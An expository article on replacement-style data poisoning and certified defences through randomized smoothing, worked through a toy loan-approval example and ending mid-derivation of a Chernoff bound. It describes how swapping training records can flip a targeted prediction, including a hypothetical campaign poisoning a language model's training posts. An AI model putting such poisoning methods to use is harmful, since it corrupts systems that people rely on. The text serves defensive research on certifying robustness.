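# Replacement attacks on training sets and the smoothing defences that certify against them

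## What is a replacing attack, and what would a guarantee against it say?

A replacing attack corrupts a machine learning model by swapping some of its training examples for others, leaving the number of examples unchanged. The attacker usually wants the trained model to get one particular case wrong. Replacing attacks are a permissive form of data poisoning, the general name for attacks on training data, because the new examples can be anything the attacker likes.

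These attacks are possible because training data often comes from strangers. Spam filters learn from emails that users flag, and recommendation systems learn from reviews that anybody can post. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that opening a user account can be enough to get bad data into such a system. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) describe two hypothetical attacks in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*. In one, a marketing campaign plants posts in shopping forums so that a language model trained on them will produce favourable text about one product. In the other, a loan applicant tampers with the bank's records to get a loan approved.

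Many defences try to find and remove suspicious training examples. Their strength is hard to judge, because a defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Other defences come with a proof that no attack up to a stated size could have changed a given prediction. One way to get such a proof is randomized smoothing, which trains models on many randomly altered versions of the data and takes a vote over their predictions. How useful the proof is depends on which attacks it covers.

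### Ten loans and one swapped record

A training set is a list of labelled examples. A learner is a procedure that turns a training set into a model, and a test input is a new case whose label the model must predict.

Suppose a bank has records of ten past borrowers, each with a yearly income in thousands and a label, repaid or defaulted. The borrowers with incomes of 20, 24, 28, 33 and 41 defaulted, and those with incomes of 38, 45, 52, 60 and 75 repaid. The bank uses a simple learner that finds the three past borrowers whose incomes are closest to a new applicant's and predicts the majority label among them.

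Now someone on 43 applies. The three closest borrowers are on 41 (defaulted), 45 (repaid) and 38 (repaid). The vote is two to one for "will repay", so the bank grants the loan.

Before the application arrives, an attacker who wants this person refused replaces the record of the borrower on 75 who repaid with that of an invented borrower on 43 who defaulted. The file still has ten records, but the closest three are now 43 (defaulted), 41 (defaulted) and 45 (repaid), so the bank refuses.

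Very little else changes. With the original file the bank lends to anyone earning more than 39, and with the altered file to anyone earning more than 46.5. Applicants outside that range get the same answer as before, so a bank that monitors only its overall results might not notice the change.

### Five kinds of tampering

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines five kinds of adversary, each with a budget b, counted in examples. The b-replacing adversary starts from a training set S and may give the learner any training set S′ of the same size that can be reordered to agree with S in all but at most b positions.

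The number of positions at which two equally long lists differ is their Hamming distance. Hanneke and colleagues write it for training sets of n examples as

d(S, S′) = the number of positions i at which Sᵢ ≠ S′ᵢ

and state the budget as a fraction η of the training set, so that their adversary can reach every S′ with d(S, S′) ≤ ηn. They leave out the reordering. For the bank this makes no difference, because its learner ignores the order of the file. In general it does matter. Move the bank's first record to the end and every position changes, which is a Hamming distance of 10, although the file holds the same ten borrowers. Neural networks can come out differently when they read the same examples in a different order, so free reordering is a real concession to the adversary.

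The table compares the replacing adversary with the other four, for a training set of m examples. The last column gives the smallest budget each would need to get the applicant on 43 refused.

| Adversary | What it may do | Size afterwards | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| b-replacing | swap up to b examples for arbitrary ones | m | 1 |
| b-label-flipping | change the labels of up to b examples | m | 1 |
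| b-adding | add up to b arbitrary examples | m to m + b | 1 |
| b-removing | delete up to b examples | m − b to m | 2 |
| b-adding-or-removing | delete up to b examples, then add up to b | m − b to m + b | 1 |

Removal is the weak attack in this example. If the attacker deletes the borrower on 45, the borrower on 52, who also repaid, joins the closest three. The defaulter on 33 gets a vote only if the attacker also deletes the borrower on 38.

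Some of these adversaries can do everything that others can. Every label flip is a replacement. For example, turning "45, repaid" into "45, defaulted" swaps one example for another with the same income. A guarantee against b replacements therefore also covers b flips. The converse fails because someone who can only flip labels cannot put a borrower with an income of 43 into the file. Every replacement is one deletion plus one insertion, so the adding-or-removing adversary can do whatever the replacing one can with the same b. Gao and colleagues regard the two as essentially equally powerful, except that replacement keeps the training set's size fixed, and their main positive results hold for both.

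Papers count the attack budget differently. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) measures an attack by the symmetric difference, the number of examples that are in one of the two training sets but not in the other. Replacing an example therefore counts as two changes, one deletion and one insertion, and so does flipping a label. A guarantee against nine insertions or deletions covers four replacements, so a reader who compares the raw numbers from two papers could overrate a defence by a factor of two.

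An attacker can replace training examples by changing a stored dataset or by contributing to one that is still being collected. In the second case, if the collector stops at a fixed number of examples, each one from the attacker takes a place that an honest example would otherwise have had. Steinhardt and colleagues study only attackers who add data, on the grounds that systems collect new data all the time, while changing old data requires a break-in. That seems right for a database that already exists, but it doesn't rule out replacement during collection.

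### Nasty noise and malicious noise

The replacing adversary has a precursor in learning theory. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) uses the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, in which a learner must find, with high probability, a rule that is wrong on only a small share of new cases. In the paper's model, m clean examples come from some distribution. The adversary, which knows the true rule, the distribution and the learning algorithm, looks at all m examples, removes the ones it chooses and adds the same number of its own.

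In the nasty noise model, the number of examples the adversary can replace is random. It follows a binomial distribution with noise rate η, as if each example had an independent chance η of adding one to the budget. With ten records and η = 0.1, the adversary gets no replacements about 35 per cent of the time, one about 39 per cent, and two or more about 26 per cent. Gao and colleagues use a fixed limit b instead of a random number and let the adversary know the test input. They describe the result as essentially the targeted version of nasty noise.

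Nasty noise is a harsher form of malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant, who founded the PAC framework, proposed in 1985. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) define both in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* Under malicious noise, a biased coin is flipped for each example, and the adversary may rewrite the example only if the coin comes up heads, which happens with probability η. The adversary chooses what to put in but not which examples to replace. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) explains that a malicious adversary, unlike a nasty one, can add bad examples but cannot remove good ones.

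Suppose only one record in the bank's file is relevant to some unusual kind of applicant. A nasty adversary allowed one replacement will always replace that record, whereas malicious noise at rate 0.1 leaves it in place nine times out of ten.

How much this matters depends on the setting. With unlimited computing time, a learner can reduce its error to the order of η under either kind of noise. For efficient learners, Blanc and colleagues prove two contrasting results. If the learner must work for every distribution of inputs, any class of rules that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, though the error rises from ε to roughly ε(1 − η) + η.

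If the distribution is fixed in advance, the gap can be arbitrarily large, assuming one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and their existence is a standard assumption in cryptography. The proof builds a learning problem in which a small part of the inputs encodes a key, and the labels of all other inputs look random to anyone without the key. The nasty adversary can use its whole budget on the inputs that encode the key, which the malicious adversary cannot do.

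When nasty noise corrupts a share η of the training examples, the error also has a lower limit, which Bshouty and colleagues proved to be 2η. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) explains why, and shows that this limit holds only for learners that must commit to a fixed yes-or-no rule. Suppose two rules disagree on a single input, which appears with probability 2η. The adversary can corrupt half of its appearances in the training set, a share η of all the examples, so that its labels look like coin tosses whichever rule is true. A learner that settles on one answer may be wrong every time the input appears, for an error of 2η, while one that answers at random is wrong half the time, for an error of η.

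Blanc then proves that, with randomized answers, the best achievable error is 3η/2 for learners that must handle any distribution and η for learners that know the distribution. It is also η when the adversary can only change labels.

### Average accuracy or one chosen applicant

Those error rates are all averages over future cases. In what the security literature calls an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to raise the average error. In an instance-targeted attack, the attacker knows the test input and cares only about that input, as happened to the applicant on 43.

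In symbols, write L(S′) for the model that the learner produces from S′. Against an indiscriminate attacker, the error to worry about is

the maximum, over all S′ within budget, of Pr[L(S′)(x) ≠ y]

where the probability is over a random new case with input x and true label y. Against an instance-targeted attacker it is

Pr[there is some S′ within budget for which L(S′)(x) ≠ y].

In the first expression, the attacker must choose one poisoned training set for all test inputs. In the second, the attacker can choose a different one for each input, so the error is at least as large as in the first and can be much larger.

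The bank's file is small enough to check. Here are five new applicants, with outcomes that the bank learns only later.

| Income | Vote of the closest three | Prediction | Outcome | Replacements needed to change the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3 to 0 for default | default | defaulted | 2 |
| 35 | 2 to 1 for default | default | defaulted | 1 |
| 43 | 2 to 1 for repayment | repay | repaid | 1 |
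| 58 | 3 to 0 for repayment | repay | repaid | 2 |
| 70 | 3 to 0 for repayment | repay | defaulted | 2 |

Without an attack, the model gets four of the five right. With one replacement, an attacker can spoil the prediction for 35 or the one for 43. No single replacement spoils both, because spoiling one takes an extra vote for repayment and spoiling the other takes an extra vote for default. The worst single poisoned file therefore lowers accuracy to 60 per cent. An attacker who can tailor the file to each applicant spoils both predictions and lowers accuracy to 40 per cent.

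Guarantees about averages don't help much against the tailored attack. Steinhardt and colleagues considered defenders who first remove outliers and then train, and derived approximate upper bounds on the average test loss under any attack that adds data. With 30 per cent added poison, they bounded the test error of an idealized defender that knows the true centre of each class at 7 per cent for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and at 10 per cent for telling photographs of dogs from photographs of fish. Film reviews were much easier to attack, and adding 3 per cent of poisoned data raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. The bounds for digits and photographs are reassuring to someone worried that the whole model will break, but an attacker could still cause the one mistake they want every time, as long as it falls within the 7 or 10 per cent.

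Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) make this complaint about earlier guarantees in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. They argue that for decisions such as loans or parole, each person should have their own guarantee.

These definitions also assume that the attacker knows a lot, typically the clean training set and the learning algorithm. Steinhardt and colleagues defend this assumption with the usual security principle that a system shouldn't rely on secrecy, and add that determined attackers can often work out the details anyway. If the learner uses random numbers, whether the attacker knows them too is a separate assumption.

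### What a certificate guarantees

A pointwise certificate is a number r attached to a single prediction, guaranteeing that no attack of size r or less could have changed that prediction. *Run-Off Election* (2023) defines it as any provable lower bound on the number of examples an adversary needs to change the prediction, so a valid certificate can understate the prediction's robustness, and a certificate of 0 is always valid but uninformative.

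Papers differ on whether a certificate of r covers attacks with exactly r replacements. Gao and colleagues explain a certificate of b as protection against b changes, but their formula only rules out attacks with fewer than b. Levine and Feizi's theorem covers attacks of exactly the certified size. Under that convention, the applicant on 58 gets a certificate of 1, because it takes two replacements to change the prediction.

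The bank could in principle find this number by trying every possible attack. If incomes are whole thousands from 1 to 200, there are 400 possible examples, which gives about 4,000 ways to replace one record and about 3.6 million ways to replace two. The number of possible attacks grows quickly even when the attacker can only delete examples. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) calculates that deleting up to two of 13 examples can produce 92 training sets, and deleting up to ten of 1,000 can produce around 10²³. The paper's tool avoids this enumeration by analysing all the altered training sets at once. For one image of a handwritten 7, it proved in 90 seconds that up to 192 poisoned examples would not have changed the prediction. Proving this by enumeration would have required training about 10⁴³² decision trees.

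The bank can work out its certificates without trying any attacks. A replacement removes one record and adds one, so it can change at most one of the three closest borrowers. That can't overturn a unanimous vote, but it may overturn a two-to-one vote. The certificate is therefore 1 for the applicants on 22, 58 and 70, and 0 for the other two. More serious certificates use the same kind of reasoning, by bounding how much of a vote the attacker can affect and comparing that with the margin.

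A certificate guarantees that the prediction would stay the same, but the prediction may still be wrong. The bank predicted, with a certificate of 1, that the applicant on 70 would repay, but the applicant defaulted. No single replacement could have changed that prediction. Gao and colleagues consider a weaker requirement, under which a certificate need only hold when the prediction is correct. They observe that a learner usually can't identify which of its predictions are correct, and that the known methods meet the stronger requirement anyway. Guarantees that a label is correct also exist, but they need further assumptions.

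To account for correctness as well, researchers report certified accuracy at r, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate of at least r. For the bank's five applicants, it is 80 per cent at r = 0, which is ordinary accuracy, 40 per cent at r = 1 (the applicants on 22 and 58), and zero at r = 2. The 40 per cent matches the accuracy under the tailored attack because the bank's certificates happen to be exact. With cautious certificates, certified accuracy is only a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

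A certified accuracy isn't much of an achievement if a model that always gives the same answer can beat it. A bank that refuses every applicant ignores its training data, so poisoning can't affect it. It would be right about three of the five applicants, so its certified accuracy would be 60 per cent at every r, which is higher than the real model's at r = 1. Rosenfeld and colleagues call such a constant classifier "infinitely robust" and draw its accuracy as a reference line in their plots.

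### Certificates from data that may already be poisoned

The bank can compute certificates only from the file it has. If somebody has already tampered with that file, a certificate apparently protects only against further tampering, which seems beside the point.

A certificate computed from the file the bank holds is enough, because Hamming distance is symmetric. Let S be the clean file, which the bank never sees, and S′ the file it holds. If the attacker replaced at most b records, S′ is within distance b of S, so S is within distance b of S′. A certificate of b computed from S′ means that every file within distance b of S′ gives the same prediction. That includes S, so the bank's prediction is the one it would have made if nobody had touched the data. Free reordering doesn't affect the argument, since any reordering can be reversed.

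An attack that succeeds with b replacements must therefore leave a prediction with a certificate below b. After the attack on the applicant on 43, the closest three records vote two to one for default, and the certificate is 0. The bank learns that one bad record could account for the refusal, which may be reason enough to have a person look at the case. It can't conclude that anyone tampered with its records, because the clean file also gives this applicant a certificate of 0.

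Attackers can also lower a certificate without changing the decision. Under the clean file, an applicant on 51 has a unanimous vote and a certificate of 1. Under the altered file, the invented borrower on 43 gets one of the three votes and the certificate drops to 0, though the bank still grants the loan.

Researchers usually compute certificates on benchmark data that they take to be clean. Certified accuracy at r is then a lower bound on accuracy after any attack of size r, even one tailored to each test input. For an organization with data of unknown quality, the certificate instead guarantees that a prediction matches the one clean data would have produced, provided that few enough examples were replaced. Someone still has to judge how many examples an attacker could have replaced, because the certificate gives no evidence about that.

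Label flipping and adding-or-removing are symmetric in the same way, but adding alone and removing alone are not, so a certificate for either must cover the reverse of the suspected attack. Drews and colleagues define robustness over the training sets from which the attacker could have started, so if ten examples may have been planted, the sets to check are those with ten examples deleted. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) makes the same point about attacks on test inputs, where the reverse of inserting words into a text is deleting them.

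The direction can determine whether there is a guarantee at all. With the original ten records and the applicant on 43, a bank that fears one of its records was planted has to check what happens when any one record is removed, and it would still approve the loan in every case. If it instead fears that somebody has deleted a record, it has to check every record that could be added, and one more defaulter on 43 would reverse the decision.

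## How does randomized smoothing turn a vote into a guarantee?

The bank could work out its certificates from the three closest records because its learner is so simple. Nobody can do the same for a neural network, where one changed example may shift millions of internal numbers in ways impossible to trace by hand. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. The guarantee depends only on the random noise the defender adds and on how the vote comes out. Researchers first developed the method against a different attack, in which the training data is clean and the attacker alters the test input.

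### Noise on a test image

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary image classifier and build a "smoothed" one from it. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. If there are two labels and the winner's vote share is p, no attacker can change the result by moving the image a distance of less than

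R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable has a 90 per cent chance of being below Φ⁻¹(0.9), which is about 1.28. With a vote share of 0.9 and noise of σ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could reach that distance by changing one pixel by 0.64 or a hundred pixels by 0.064 each.

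With more than two labels, the radius also depends on the runner-up's share. It becomes σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the winner's share of the vote and p_B is the runner-up's. If the runner-up has 0.05 of the vote and other labels split the rest, the radius in the example rises to 0.73.

The formula assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it can be as large as the defender likes. In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence that had worked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images, because it has to recognize images through the noise. With σ = 0.25, it got 67 per cent of test images right, and 49 per cent were both right and certified safe within a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, ordinary accuracy fell to 44 per cent, but 12 per cent of images were still both right and certified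 safe within a radius of 3.

Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed the defence and proved a guarantee for it using differential privacy, a theory of how to limit the influence of any one part of the input on the output. Li and colleagues had then improved the bound. Both formulas certify smaller radii than the smoothed classifier has.

### The same idea for any function

Nothing in this argument requires the input to be an image. Rosenfeld and colleagues restate it for any function h that returns 0 or 1 and any smoothing distribution μ. The vote share of the answer 1 is

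G(μ, h) = Pr[h(z) = 1], where z is drawn from μ

and the smoothed output is 1 if G is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. An attack on the input replaces μ with some other distribution ρ. In the image example, μ is a cloud of noisy images centred on the original, and ρ is the same cloud centred on the altered image.

A smoothing guarantee then consists of a distance d between distributions and a function f such that, for every possible h,

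μ and ρ produce the same majority whenever d(μ, ρ) ≤ f(G(μ, h)).

The more lopsided the vote, the further apart the two distributions can be while the guarantee still holds. With Gaussian noise, d is the distance the attacker moves the image, divided by σ, and f(p) is |Φ⁻¹(p)|. For other kinds of noise, the main task is to find a suitable d and f.

### Two simple bounds

The easiest choice of d is the total variation distance t, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The vote share is the probability of the event "h returns 1", so an attack that changes μ to ρ can't move the vote share by more than t. A majority of 0.9 therefore survives any attack with t below 0.4. With several labels, the winner might lose t while the runner-up gains t, so the margin between them has to exceed 2t.

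The noise must therefore blur the difference the attack makes. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) show in *RAB* that no certificate is possible if μ and ρ don't overlap at all. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove a more general converse in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. If some noise protects every possible classifier whenever the margin exceeds δ, then no shift available to the attacker can move the noise distribution by more than δ in total variation.

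Noise that works well against one kind of attack may be useless against another. Certifying against attackers who may change every pixel by a small amount requires noise whose variance grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so in large enough images the noise obscures the picture.

The total variation bound also makes poor use of a near-unanimous vote. Even if p is 1, t has to stay below ½. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has no such ceiling. It is the average of log(ρ(z)/μ(z)) when z is drawn from ρ, and it grows without limit as the distributions separate. A bound that Rosenfeld and colleagues take from *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (2020) guarantees the same majority whenever

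KL(ρ ‖ μ) ≤ −½ log(4p(1 − p))

with natural logarithms. At p = 0.9 the right-hand side is about 0.51.

The formula comes from treating h's output on a random z as a coin toss that lands on 1 with probability p before the attack and q after it. Processing samples cannot increase the KL divergence between their distributions, so the divergence between the two coins is at most that between ρ and μ. To overturn the majority, the attacker must lower q to ½. The divergence of a fair coin from one with bias p is ½ log(½ / p) + ½ log(½ / (1 − p)), which simplifies to the expression above.

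### The worst function that fits the votes

Both bounds are weaker than they could be, because they summarize the difference between μ and ρ in a single number. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) instead search all the functions that would have produced the observed vote share p under μ for the one with the lowest vote share under ρ. The defender's own function is one of these candidates, so if the worst candidate keeps its majority, the defender's function does too.

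The search has a simple solution, even though there are infinitely many functions. We sort all possible noisy inputs z by the ratio μ(z)/ρ(z), largest first, and assign the answer 1 down the list until the chosen inputs have a total probability of p under μ, splitting the last group if necessary. These inputs account for the observed vote with the smallest possible total probability under ρ, which is the lowest vote share that the attack could leave.

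This ordering is optimal by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 for a problem in statistics. A statistician sees one sample and has to decide which of two distributions it came from, with as few missed detections as possible and a fixed limit on false alarms. The best rule is to sort the possible samples by the ratio of their probabilities under the two distributions. Weber and colleagues connect this problem to smoothing, where a certificate holds when the noise makes the clean and attacked inputs hard enough to tell apart.

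When the noise is uniform over a box, the attack shifts the box. For the worst function, as many votes as possible come from the part of the old box outside the new one, and the shift removes them all. The vote share falls by exactly the total variation distance, so the simple bound is the best possible.

With Gaussian noise, the ratio changes steadily along the direction of the attack, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. After an attack of size s, its vote share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ). In the running example, an attack of size 0.5 could lower the share from 0.9 to 0.61, and one of size 0.64, the radius the formula gives, could lower it to one half.

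For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, the three methods certify these radii:

| Vote share | Total variation | KL divergence | Neyman–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.55 |

The three methods give nearly the same bound when the vote is close. As the vote becomes more lopsided, the total variation bound levels off at about 0.67 while the other two keep growing.

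The Neyman–Pearson bound is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the worst function with those shares changes its answer just beyond the radius. The defender's actual classifier may be much safer. Cohen and colleagues construct one whose smoothed prediction no attack can change, even though the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. Certifying a larger radius requires some knowledge of how the classifier works. Lee and colleagues use such knowledge for decision trees, whose structure is simple enough to exploit.

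### Moving the noise to the training data

Since h can be any function, it can be the entire process of training a model and running it on a test input. The training set is then part of the input to h, so the defender can apply the noise to it. Rosenfeld and colleagues did this in 2020, as did Weber and colleagues, who describe Rosenfeld's paper as concurrent work. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) also did so in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*.

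Each vote now comes from a model trained on a separately altered copy of the training set. The same proofs apply, but μ and ρ are distributions over training sets, and data poisoning is the attack that changes one into the other.

In the bank's file, the three borrowers closest to the applicant on 58 all repaid. Suppose that before each run the bank flips each label in the file independently with probability 0.2 and then predicts as usual. It predicts repayment if at least two of those three borrowers' labels are unchanged, which has probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

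Suppose an attacker flips one label before the bank adds its noise. That label ends up with its original value with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8, so the total variation distance is 0.6. By the simple bound, the vote share could fall to 0.296, so this bound gives no certificate. The KL divergence is 0.83, over the limit of 0.49 for a vote share of 0.896, so the KL bound gives no certificate either.

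The Neyman–Pearson search finds the worst function, which first assigns "repay" to every file in which the attacked label has its original value. Those files have probability 0.8 without the attack and 0.2 with it. The remaining 0.096 of the function's 0.896 vote share has to come from files where the label has the other value. Such files are four times as likely after the attack, so the 0.096 becomes 0.384. The total after the attack is 0.584, still a majority, so the prediction is safe against any one label flip. For two flips the same method gives 0.296, which is below a majority, so the certificate covers only one flip.

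The bank could have found this more easily by looking at the three labels. It would also have seen that the worst single flip leaves a vote share of 0.704, higher than the 0.584 that smoothing guarantees. Smoothing gives a lower figure because it has to allow for the worst function that fits the vote, and a majority of three labels is not that function. The advantage of smoothing is that the calculation would be the same if a neural network had produced the 0.896.

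The certificate applies to the smoothed learner, whose answer may differ from the ordinary learner's. It also covers only the kind of change that the noise makes. Random label flips can't protect the bank against an invented borrower with an income of 43. Flipping labels leaves incomes unchanged, so the training files the noise could produce before the attack don't overlap with those it could produce afterwards, and the result of Weber and colleagues then gives no certificate.

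### Estimating the vote from samples

The bank can compute its vote share exactly because only three labels matter. With a neural network, the defender can't compute the share exactly and has to estimate it from a finite number of runs. An estimate that is too high would make the certificate too large, so the defender uses a cautious lower bound instead.

Cohen and colleagues use a first batch of 100 runs only to guess the winning label, then a separate batch of 100,000 runs to measure how often that label wins. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the second count to find the label's lowest plausible true vote share. If the label wins k of n runs, this lower bound is the share at which k or more wins would occur with probability exactly α, a small failure probability that the defender chooses. Wang and colleagues write this bound as the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and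 n − k + 1.

If a label wins 900 runs out of 1,000 and α is 0.001, the lower bound on its true probability of winning is about 0.87. The defender uses this bound instead of the observed 0.9, which shrinks the certified radius for σ = 0.5 from 0.64 to 0.56. If the lower bound isn't above one half, the procedure abstains and issues no certificate.

Sampling also limits the radius that a unanimous vote can certify. If all n runs agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which approaches 1 slowly as n grows. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, a thousand unanimous runs certify a radius of 1.23, and a hundred thousand certify only 1.91.

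A certificate of this kind can be wrong. With α = 0.001, there is at most a 0.1 per cent chance that the procedure returns a radius in which the smoothed prediction is not constant. This risk comes from the defender's random draws, and more runs tighten the bound but never make it certain. The risk seems small for a single prediction, but it adds up for an organization that issues millions of them.

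It matters more when the noise is on the training data, because the defender normally trains one collection of models and uses it for every test input, so an unlucky collection could invalidate many certificates at once. Wang and colleagues therefore divide α by the number of test inputs, which is the standard Bonferroni correction. For 1,000 test inputs and an overall failure probability of 0.001, each certificate is allowed a failure probability of one in a million. All 1,000 certificates then hold with probability at least 99.9 per cent, however their errors are related.

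A certificate describes the majority over infinitely many runs, while a working system decides from a limited number. Cohen and colleagues note that an attack just inside the certified radius can't reverse the majority, but it may bring the vote so close to a tie that the system can't determine which label is ahead and abstains. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, their classifier abstained 12 per cent of the time with 100 runs and 1 per cent with 10,000. If a bank's system abstains on a loan application, that may be nearly as bad for the applicant as a refusal.

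The larger difficulty is the amount of computation. Cohen and colleagues could certify one ImageNet photograph in 110 seconds because each of the 100,000 runs only passed a noisy image through a network that was already trained. When the noise is added to the training data, every run requires training a new model. Wang and colleagues trained 10,000 models, but these were two-layer networks trained on just 100 images of handwritten digits. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, call retraining from scratch for every sample "wildly intractable". They avoided it by using a linear classifier whose vote they could bound with a formula. Later methods reduced the computation in each run by training on a small random part of the data.

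## What did the first use of smoothing on training data prove?

Rosenfeld and colleagues added noise to the training labels but not the inputs, so their certificates are for label flips. They proved a bound on how many labels can be flipped without changing the result of a vote, then built a linear classifier for which the bound can be computed without random sampling. Later authors disagree about whether Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed anything about replacement attacks.

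### The cost of one flip

Suppose each training label is 0 or 1. An attacker flips r of the labels, and the defender then flips each label independently with probability q before training. We compare μ, the distribution that the defender's noise produces from the clean labels, with ρ, the distribution it produces from the attacked ones.

Labels that the attacker left alone have the same distribution under both, so they add nothing to the KL divergence. A label that the attacker flipped ends up with its original value with probability 1 − q under μ and q under ρ. Its divergence is (1 − q) log((1 − q)/q) + q log(q/(1 − q)), which simplifies to (1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q). Because the noise on each label is independent, the divergences add up:

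KL(ρ ‖ μ) = r (1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)

The general KL bound protects the majority as long as this total is at most −½ log(4p(1 − p)), where p is the winner's vote share. Solving for r gives the certificate:

r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q))

Each certified flip uses up a fixed amount of a total set by the vote share. When q = 0.1, that amount is 1.76. A vote share of 0.99 gives a total of 1.61, which is too little to certify any flips. A share of 0.9999 gives 3.91, enough to certify two.

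| Noise q | Cost of one flip | Flips certified at p = 0.9 | At p = 0.99 | At p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.758 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.339 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 0.081 | 6 | 19 | 48 |
| 0.475 | 0.005 | 102 | 322 | 781 |

More noise reduces how much each label flipped by the attacker can change the vote, but it also spoils more of the labels in each run, which pulls the vote towards an even split. At q = ½ the attacker's flips have no effect, but every label is random and the models have nothing to learn from.

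With more than two labels, the defender's noise replaces a label with one of the others at random, so each particular wrong label appears less often. An attacker's flip is then easier to distinguish from the noise and uses up more of the certificate's budget. At q = 0.1, the amount used per flip rises from 1.76 with two labels to 3.91 with ten.

The formula is conservative: Rosenfeld and colleagues found that an exact calculation, the Neyman–Pearson search, certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote share. At q = 0.1, the search certifies one flip for a vote share of 0.99 and three for 0.9999. The search can take a lot of computation to set up. Their published algorithm uses the formula.

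### Why sampling would not do

The defender has to train a new model for every vote, but reducing the compute per model would not have solved the problem on its own. To show that a vote share is at least 0.9999, with a failure probability of 0.001, the defender needs about 69,000 runs that all agree. At q = 0.1, this certifies the prediction against two flips.

To certify each additional flip, the losing side's share of the vote must be about 34 times smaller. Certifying ten flips requires a share of around 10⁻¹⁶, which would take about 50 quadrillion unanimous runs to establish. The vote can be less lopsided at higher noise levels, but Rosenfeld and colleagues used noise levels of 0.1 or lower on four of their five datasets. They therefore needed a learner that took little compute to retrain and a way to calculate its vote share instead of estimating it.

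### A prediction that is a weighted sum of labels

Least-squares classification met both needs. The defender converts each input into k numbers, called features, then fits a linear function of the features to the labels 0 and 1 by minimizing the squared errors. The model predicts 1 if the function's value for the test input is at least ½. With two classes, this regression is equivalent to Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classification method.

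Let X be the matrix of training features, y the list of training labels and h(x) the features of the test input. The fitted coefficients are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Multiplying them by h(x) gives the score, which we can also write as

score = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ, where α = X(XᵀX)⁻¹h(x)ᵀ

The weights α depend on the training inputs and the test input but not on the labels, so the defender can compute them once and reuse them for every noisy set of labels. "Retraining" then only means adding up a different set of weights.

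Suppose the bank fits a straight line to its ten records, with income as the only feature besides a constant. For the applicant on 58, the borrower on 75 gets a weight of 0.31, the one on 60 gets 0.22 and the one on 20 gets −0.04. The weights of the five borrowers who repaid add up to a score of 0.89, so the bank predicts repayment. If an attacker relabels the borrower on 75 as "defaulted", the score falls to 0.58 and the bank still lends. If the attacker also relabels the borrower on 60, it falls to 0.36 and the bank refuses.

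Rosenfeld and colleagues add a regularization term to the formula, replacing XᵀX with XᵀX + λI, to keep the fit from depending too heavily on a few labels. Without this term, the classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s got almost every test image right when there was no attack, but its predictions were certified against far fewer label flips. The term made little difference with ten classes.

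The paper's rule for choosing λ leaves a small gap in the guarantee because it uses an estimate of label noise computed from the training labels. An attacker who flips labels can therefore change λ, and with it the weights, which the proof assumes are fixed. To get the full guarantee, a defender has to choose λ without using labels that an attacker might have changed.

### A bound instead of a sample

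The defender still needs the probability that noisy labels push the score to the wrong side of ½. Write S for the score with noisy labels, and suppose the model predicts 1. For any positive number t, the quantity e^(t(½ − S)) is at least 1 whenever S is ½ or less, and it is never negative. Its average is therefore at least as large as the probability that S is ½ or less. This is the Chernoff bound:

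Pr[S ≤ ½] ≤ e^(t/2) × E[e^(−tα₁y₁′)] × … × E[e^(−tαₙyₙ′)]

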